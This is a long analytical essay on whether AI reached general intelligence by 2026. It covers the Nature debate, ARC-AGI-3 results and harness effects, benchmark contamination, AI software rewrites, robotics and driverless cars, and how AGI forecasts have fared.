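In February 2026 four researchers from the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that large language models already had general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks work in philosophy, Mikhail Belkin in machine learning and Leon Bergen in linguistics. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argued that we judge other people's intelligence from their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way.

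Johnson, describing their argument for the University of California, says they sort the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They thought the leading models had reached the first two levels, and that demanding the third would be unfair because very few people reach it. By the end of the year, AI had also produced some evidence at the third level, in mathematics.

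Chen and his colleagues mostly answer objections by pointing out that a person could fail the same test. They note that nobody knows everything and that people have false memories too. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so in their view intelligence does not require movement. A summary in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, drew sharp criticism from philosophers. One of them, Daniel Story, noted that Chen and his colleagues dismiss the demand for motor control as biased towards humans, even though their definition covers almost everything human minds do. Story's objection is fair, because Hawking's example shows that a person can be brilliant with very little movement, but not that controlling a body takes no intelligence.

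Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, objected that good answers alone never prove intelligence. In principle, an enormous look-up table could contain a suitable reply to every possible message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin thinks we can infer intelligence from other people's behaviour because we have good reason to believe that they produce that behaviour much as we do.

This refutes any definition that mentions only outputs, but it is weaker evidence about real machines. A table with a reply to every message of 100 characters, using an alphabet of 30, would need 30¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁴⁸, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A machine that fits into a data centre must therefore work out most of its replies from something more general than a list. Maudlin answers that language models show how much smaller an unintelligent system can be, but this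 assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

In *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that machines and people are not comparable black boxes. We do not fully understand what produces human behaviour, so we have no alternative to explaining it by intelligence. We do have an alternative for a language model, because we know that it works by predicting tokens. Boden's orchestra example suggests an answer, because physics can account for every vibration in a concert hall and the melody is still there. In the same way, a model might predict the next step of a proof by reasoning about the proof. Applied to people, Vannacci's rule would also have the strange consequence that we would lose our reason to call one another intelligent if neuroscientists ever explained exactly how neurons produce speech.

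Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also replied, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, as in Legg and Hutter's definition, and that success on well-known tests does not establish such competence. They compare language models to pigeons that psychologists trained in the 1960s to pick out photographs containing people. The pigeons succeeded with new pictures, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

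They have better evidence from an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave confident answers. That difference could cause serious harm in a hospital. But developers can measure and try to correct a difference in behaviour, and this one does not show that the models lack general intelligence altogether.

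Quattrociocchi and colleagues also point to AI's modest economic effects. This is weaker evidence, because firms can be slow to adopt even a very capable technology.

The most important disagreement may be about learning. Chen and his colleagues write that a chess master who took ten years to become one is as good as one who took a single year. The two are equally good at chess, but most people would expect the faster learner to do better at a game new to both.

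### Games without instructions

François Chollet, a computer scientist, has argued since 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". In its first two benchmarks, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies the rule to a new grid.

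The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a third benchmark, made up of 135 small computer games. Each shows a 64-by-64 grid and accepts a few simple actions, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. They keep 110 of the games private.

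For each level that an AI completes, the score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the number a fairly good human player needed. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and anything the AI fails to complete scores zero.

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. A model that finished only the easy first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored about 6.7%, so the leading models had made very little progress. The paper reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person might well fail some.

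Scores then rose very fast. By the summer GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September with two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% in November.

#### Why one model has two scores

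A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Under the standard harness, a model is like a chess player who can see the board and her own notes but can't remember why she made her last move.

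Memory made a large difference to scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness even on its lowest reasoning setting, well above its best standard score. OpenAI had already found the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

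A harness can also give a model too much help. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes one that researchers designed after studying a few of the public games. That harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software custom-made for the benchmark.

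The adapted score is legitimate by that rule, and it gives the fairer comparison with people, who also remembered their thinking between moves. The standard score shows how well a model selects what is worth writing down, which models still need to improve at. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

#### What the scores mean

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared "the AGI era" based on the 99.9% result. The test's makers call the result a major milestone but do not claim that the model is AGI. They also point out that the games are small, predictable worlds with fixed goals. The model also doesn't have to decide to play, because the standard instructions published in March tell it that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not how.

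Within those limits the result is impressive. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient for longer. But the model is much more expensive than people. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

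Practice may explain some of the success. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that developers had trained models on many artificial puzzles like those in its first two benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, correctly named the colours of cells, though its instructions gave only numbers. Developers could likewise model thousands of practice games on the 25 public ones. A model trained on these would still have to learn the private games, which differ from the public ones, but its score would be weaker evidence that it could learn something entirely unlike the games it had practised.

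Other results suggest that success on one kind of puzzle does not automatically carry over to another. ARC Prize's *Results* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% on the second benchmark but only 5.81% on the third. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reports scoring 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for the third benchmark with an open-weight model running offline on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices, none decisive on its own, so such a score reflects the engineer's skill as well as the model's intelligence.

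Marcus welcomed GPT-6 Astra's use of a compact symbolic notation to record a game's rules and objects, since he had long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he expects the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth benchmark in early 2027, and Faisal says it will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

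### Leaked answers and faulty tests

The problem of practice affects many benchmarks besides ARC-AGI. Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that AGI is impossible, argue that benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability because developers can optimise for the tests, deliberately or not.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects. An AI has to repair each program, and the project's own tests check the repair. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently and finding material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected repairs that worked. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

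The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. They made up 59.4% of the 138 problems audited, but that rate cannot be applied to the whole benchmark because the 138 were not a random sample. The two kinds of fault also affect scores in opposite ways, since remembered solutions raise them and tests that reject correct repairs lower them. The audit therefore showed that the scores were unreliable, but not whether they were too high overall.

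Landgrebe and Smith also compare it with SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that uses some private code to prevent leaks. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro at its release, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older benchmark. They acknowledge that some of the gap must come from harder problems.

Multiple-choice tests provide clearer signs of leakage. Researchers hid one of the wrong options in some questions, and some commercial models could guess it. Someone who knows the subject can supply the right answer but has little chance of guessing a wrong answer the examiner made up.

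Companies can also inflate a score by choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers from two models, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and released only the best-scoring one. If a company tests 20 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 19 points too high. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure.

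Their criticism is a good reason to distrust small score differences between models and very high scores on old public tests. It is less convincing as a general explanation of what AI can do.

#### Large software projects

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original contained about 535,000 lines of code. With one engineer supervising, Claude produced the Rust version in 11 days. Claude could not have relied on a leaked answer, because no finished Rust version of Bun existed.

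*The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, an article that Engineer's Codex published in November 2026, describes another case, in which GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The job took about three and a half months, and one engineer did most of it with support from a team. That engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the same work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

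These projects count against the idea that high programming scores come mainly from remembered answers. They do not show that a model can plan a large program from scratch, because in a rewrite the old program defines what the new one should do, and programmers can compare the two. Working code may also be hard to maintain. Landgrebe and Smith say that AI-generated code has high error rates and often causes outages, but they add in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. With that qualification, their view is compatible with what happened at Bun and GitHub.

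METR's time horizons and the mathematical proofs of 2026 support the same conclusion. None of this evidence depends on leaked answers, but it comes from areas where a computer can check much of the work. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that current models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether they are right. If so, success in mathematics and programming is weak evidence of what models can do in fields such as teaching or management, where good feedback is slow and disputed.

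### Robots and cars

Hendrycks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and the ARC Prize Foundation all leave out physical skill, which Boden included. Progress in physical skill has been real but uneven.

General-purpose language models can now control a robot to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. That is remarkable for a model best known for writing and programming, but a person who failed at about four in ten physical tasks would need constant help. A real room would probably be harder than a simulation.

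Models designed for robots do better at specific jobs. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in which a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. At that rate, a robot handling 1,000 parts in a shift would fail 40 times, which might still be too often without a person nearby. The trial also took place on production lines, which are far more orderly than a kitchen.

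Driverless cars have the longest record outside the laboratory. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer crashes involving injury than for comparable human drivers. But on 11 November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused its freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. By the end of the month, according to Carscoops, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls and had no fix yet for one of them.

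The safety record and the freeway incidents are compatible, because a car can be very good at avoiding collisions and still mishandle an unusual situation that any human driver would understand. A driver who understands why patrol cars are spread across a road doesn't treat them as obstacles to steer around. This is Boden's relevance problem on the road. Such failures are rare enough that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, but they are serious, and its cars are staying off the freeways for now because of them.

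### Boden's five capacities in 2026

| Capacity | What current systems do | Weakness or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Interpret images and video, and use software by looking at the screen | Much less dependable than their language |
| Language | Converse, write and explain on almost any subject | Often too confident and too agreeable |
| Learning | Work out unfamiliar games and keep notes | Normally do not change after release |
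| Creativity | Make unusual combinations and prove open conjectures | People usually choose the questions |
| Motor control | Pack parts in a factory and drive in cities | Depend on familiar, orderly surroundings |
| Cooperation | See, plan and act within a single task | Unreliable when a task needs a body |

**Vision** now involves more than recognising objects. OSWorld 2.0, a demanding test, requires a model to carry out tasks on a computer by looking at the screen and using its programs. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, at roughly 40 minutes a task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That performance is useful but well short of what people expect from a competent office worker. The test also uses flat screens, which are much easier to interpret than a crowded room.

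Machines meet Boden's standard most clearly in language. They use it on nearly every sort of problem, and the remaining objections are mostly about judgement, such as when to express doubt or disagree with the user. Creativity comes next. Machines have been creative in mathematics, design and short fiction, but they have a much weaker record of choosing questions worth asking.

People disagree most about learning. GPT-6.2 Astra can work out a new game in fewer moves than most people, and Frieder's agents learned games only by reading and writing notes. This is exactly what intelligence requires under Chollet's definition, but it may not count as long-term learning under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because the model's weights are the same after the game as before it.

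Notes are a form of memory that people rely on too, but they work best for things that someone can put into words. A nurse who has taken blood from hundreds of patients has learned how a vein feels under her finger, and a beginner could not learn that from her notes. Notes also pile up. A model that wrote 1,000 words a day would have 250,000 words after a working year, and each morning it would have to find the few that mattered. The standard ARC-AGI-3 scores show that the best models are still imperfect at choosing what to record during a short game.

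AI systems improve with experience over months, because developers can train a new version on what earlier ones did. But none of the results above shows a single assistant getting better at its own job each week over a long period. This kind of learning is the biggest gap between current machines and what Boden meant by learning across the board.

**Motor control** is the furthest behind. The best systems are still specialists, as they were in 2016. A robot that packs car parts well may be no use in a nursery.

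The way these capacities work together has changed more than Boden expected. The programs of 2016 were separate and narrow, but a single model can now read a request, look at a screen, write a program to solve the problem and check the result. It can even make a fair attempt at moving a simulated body. A good test of the whole list would be to give one system an unfamiliar job with some physical work and changing duties, then compare its performance in the first and twelfth months.

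## How the predictions have fared

Although Boden never set a pass mark for AGI, she said several times how long she thought it would take to achieve.

### Boden's forecasts

The earliest of these forecasts was about consciousness, not AGI. In March 2015 an interviewer asked Boden whether she expected to see conscious robots like the one in the film *Ex Machina*. She did not rule them out, but thought they were "very far in the future", if they ever came, as quoted in *We must pull together to grasp consciousness* (Else, 2015).

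Boden gave her Cambridge talk on 19 June 2015. In the abstract, *Human-level AI* (Boden, 2015), she wrote that AGI "isn't on the horizon" and might never be achieved, but she gave no date. The remark that anyone expecting AGI within a century would be disappointed comes from a listener's paraphrase in a blog post, so she may have put it less firmly.

In June 2016 Boden told Oxford University Press that AI could equal human intelligence in principle, but that in practice "it probably won't". Asked about the Singularity in an IBM interview, published by ITWeb as *Q & A with veteran AI scientist Margaret Boden*, she doubted "that computing will ever fully replicate the potential of the human mind" and said it would certainly not happen "within the next few decades". The interview must date from 2016 or later, because the biography printed with it mentions an appointment she received that year.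 In March 2017 she wrote for Robohub that AGI was "certainly not in our foreseeable future".

Boden gave her most precise prediction in September 2017, when she told O'Connell that she was "sceptical about them having AGI, never mind ASI, within this century". She said that some people expected AGI by 2030, which was only 13 years away, and added, "That is nonsense in my humble opinion."

These statements are more consistent than they first appear. Boden was certain about the next few decades and only sceptical about the rest of the century, and forecasters should be less sure about longer periods. The exceptions are the blogger's version of the Cambridge talk and her 2018 remark to Bealing about "sheer fantasy", which had no time limit. When the British Academy pressed her for a guess later that year, Boden said only that she didn't think robots would be intelligent enough to take over.

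### The optimists' dates

In 1965, I. J. Good made one of the first dated forecasts. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". Because enthusiasts had been making such claims for decades, he also gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, which could reproduce more facts than any person but was far from superhuman in general. The 2030 date has not yet passed.

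On page 149 of her 2016 book, Boden gives Ray Kurzweil's dates as 2030 for AGI and 2045 for the Singularity. Kurzweil did give 2045 for the Singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but he gave 2029 for a machine that could pass the Turing test, which he treated as a sign of human-level intelligence. Fisher and Severini point out that by the Singularity Kurzweil meant the merging of human and machine intelligence, so machines could surpass people by 2045 without his prediction coming true. He kept the 2029 and 2045 dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

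### What surveys of experts found

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question was when machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming science continued without major disruption. In the combined answers, the chance was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. In a smaller survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

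Other participants answered a question about occupations instead of tasks. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every job by 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. This is odd, because jobs are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. One possible reason is that people answering the question about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.

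A small change in the form of the question had a large effect on the answers. Half of the participants received probabilities and gave years, such as the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50%. The other half received years and gave probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of machines doing every task at 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's put it at 2057, 34 years away.

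The results also depend on how researchers combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that researchers must use judgement both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in merging the curves. Suppose one expert is certain that AGI will arrive in 2035 and another is certain that it will arrive in 2205. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance by 2035, the first expert's date, while averaging their dates gives 2120, which both experts are certain is wrong.

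In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey about methods rather than dates. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of the survey's 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Most respondents therefore agreed with Boden that AI needed new ideas. But little can be inferred about timing, since someone who expected those ideas within five years could have given the same answer. It is also unclear which methods counted as current. Developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is scaling an old approach or adding a new one.

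### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

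The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it passes 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

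By the same method, the chance by 2039 is about 20%. Most of these experts would agree with Boden that AGI is unlikely by 2030, though few would call the idea nonsense. They disagree with her about the rest of the century. But their definition is easier to meet than hers because it leaves out physical work and emotion.

People who follow AI full time often expect faster progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. Voss reports that in January 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. But in April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved a related forecast earlier. This forecast was for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved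 from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is reasonable, but a date that moves by more than a year in three months should not be taken as precise.

By the autumn some forecasts were shorter still. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ended its list of nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report does not define AGI, so nobody will be able to mark that prediction properly. Benaich marks his own predictions each year. Of the ten from 2025, he judged two correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

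The choice of forecasters matters too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says Metaculus, a public forecasting website, may have a similar problem because its users seem unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median estimate of only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. ChatGPT had not come out, and their definition required some robotics, so we can't tell how much of the difference from later forecasts comes from forecasters changing their minds.

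### Scoring a forecast before it falls due

It is too early to know whether Boden was right about 2030 or 2100, but long-range forecasts usually rest on shorter-range claims, which we can check.

In her 2015 abstract, Boden named three obstacles to AGI: relevance, computer vision and the lack of a semantic web. The semantic web was a plan to label the contents of the internet so that programs could interpret them. Nobody completed it, but language models learned from unlabelled text instead, so its absence turned out not to matter much. Computer vision has improved enormously, though models still handle images less reliably than text. Judging relevance remains a weakness, but a far smaller one than in 2015. The reasons she gave for her forecast are therefore much weaker than they were, though the forecast could still come true for other reasons.

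Vinge's case is almost the reverse, because his reasons have held up better than his predicted date of 2023. He relied largely on the growth of computing power, which continued, and he expected automation to reach "higher and higher level jobs", which it has begun to do.

Some narrower forecasts about AI have also come due or been overtaken by events. Todd (2026) collected a number of these, including his own, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. The time horizon is METR's measure, taken at 80% reliability instead of 50%.

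| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon (median expert) | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
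| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | By November 2026 |

The last forecast dates from December 2024. Less than two years later, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. In November 2026 it helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the panel gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

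One event cannot show that a probability of 60% was wrong, but forecasters can compare such estimates using the Brier score. This is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Someone who gave 81% scores about 0.04, the median expert, at 60%, scores 0.16, and someone who gave 30% scores 0.49. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, for a score of 0.86. He expected rapid progress in general, so his low estimate shows how much the mathematical results surprised even people who took AGI seriously.

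Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now. Progress most exceeded expectations in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

#### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows how much a surprise should change a forecast. Suppose someone compares two possibilities: AGI is near, meaning that it arrives by 2040, or it is far off, meaning that it arrives later or never. The rule is

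new odds = old odds × P(event if far off) / P(event if near)

Suppose this person starts with odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%, that AGI is far off. A single AI system then learns to hold a rich conversation, write large programs and prove open conjectures. If that was six times as likely to happen by 2026 in a world where AGI is near as in one where it is far off, the odds fall to 9 × 1/6, or 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%.

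All these numbers are invented, and people dispute the ratio most. A sceptic might say that such a system was only 1.5 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not, because skill at mathematics and programming has little to do with general intelligence. The odds against near-term AGI would then be 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. An enthusiast might choose a ratio of 20, which would lower that probability to 31%. The two could agree about what AI did in 2026 and about the odds beforehand, and still reach very different probabilities.

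The same evidence is also easy to count twice. If similar models prove three famous conjectures within a few months, we shouldn't divide the odds by six for each proof. After the first, anyone would expect more, so the later ones are much less surprising.

### Two records of failure

Sceptics can reply that AI's history justifies a low ratio. Enthusiasts have repeatedly treated a success as a sign that AGI was close, and the solved task has proved narrower than they expected. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Hospitals still need radiologists, partly because the job involves much more than reading scans. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September and graded four as failures, including Hinton's. The other three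 were Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code. The one correct forecast was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Five forecasts are too few to conclude much from, and the website deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing ones. Some of the failed forecasts were also close. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months. He also reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which many people considered extreme. These errors are of months or a few years, while the researchers' estimate for mathematics was off by almost three decades.

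People also joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. SelfAwarePatterns' *Human level AI is always 20 years in the future* (2014) describes a study which found that predictions had clustered 15 to 25 years ahead for about sixty years, and that experts did no better than anyone else. The large surveys since then fit this pattern less well. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2061, and in 2022 the date was 2060. Because the date hardly moved, the wait shortened from 45 years to 38, instead of staying constant as the joke implies. In the 2023 survey it fell to 24 years.

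Optimists can answer that the sceptics' record is no better. Hubert Dreyfus scorned chess programs and then lost to one. Boden gave her Cambridge audience examples of tasks she said machines would be unable to do for a very long time, and machines can now do most of them. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would make rapid progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd, but it came true in a little over a year.

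Both records are less informative than they look. If AGI arrives in 2035, every forecast of an earlier date will have failed, just as it would if AGI never arrived. Similarly, the sceptics' claims that machines will never do certain things can be refuted but never proved, so the number refuted can only grow, even if progress is slow.

Forecasts that name a measurable result and a date are fairer to both sides, because they can be wrong if the result comes either earlier or later than predicted. In the past two years, most such forecasts about AI's abilities have been wrong because the result came earlier. Boden's forecast for 2030 has a date, but she never said what a machine would have to do by then to prove her wrong.
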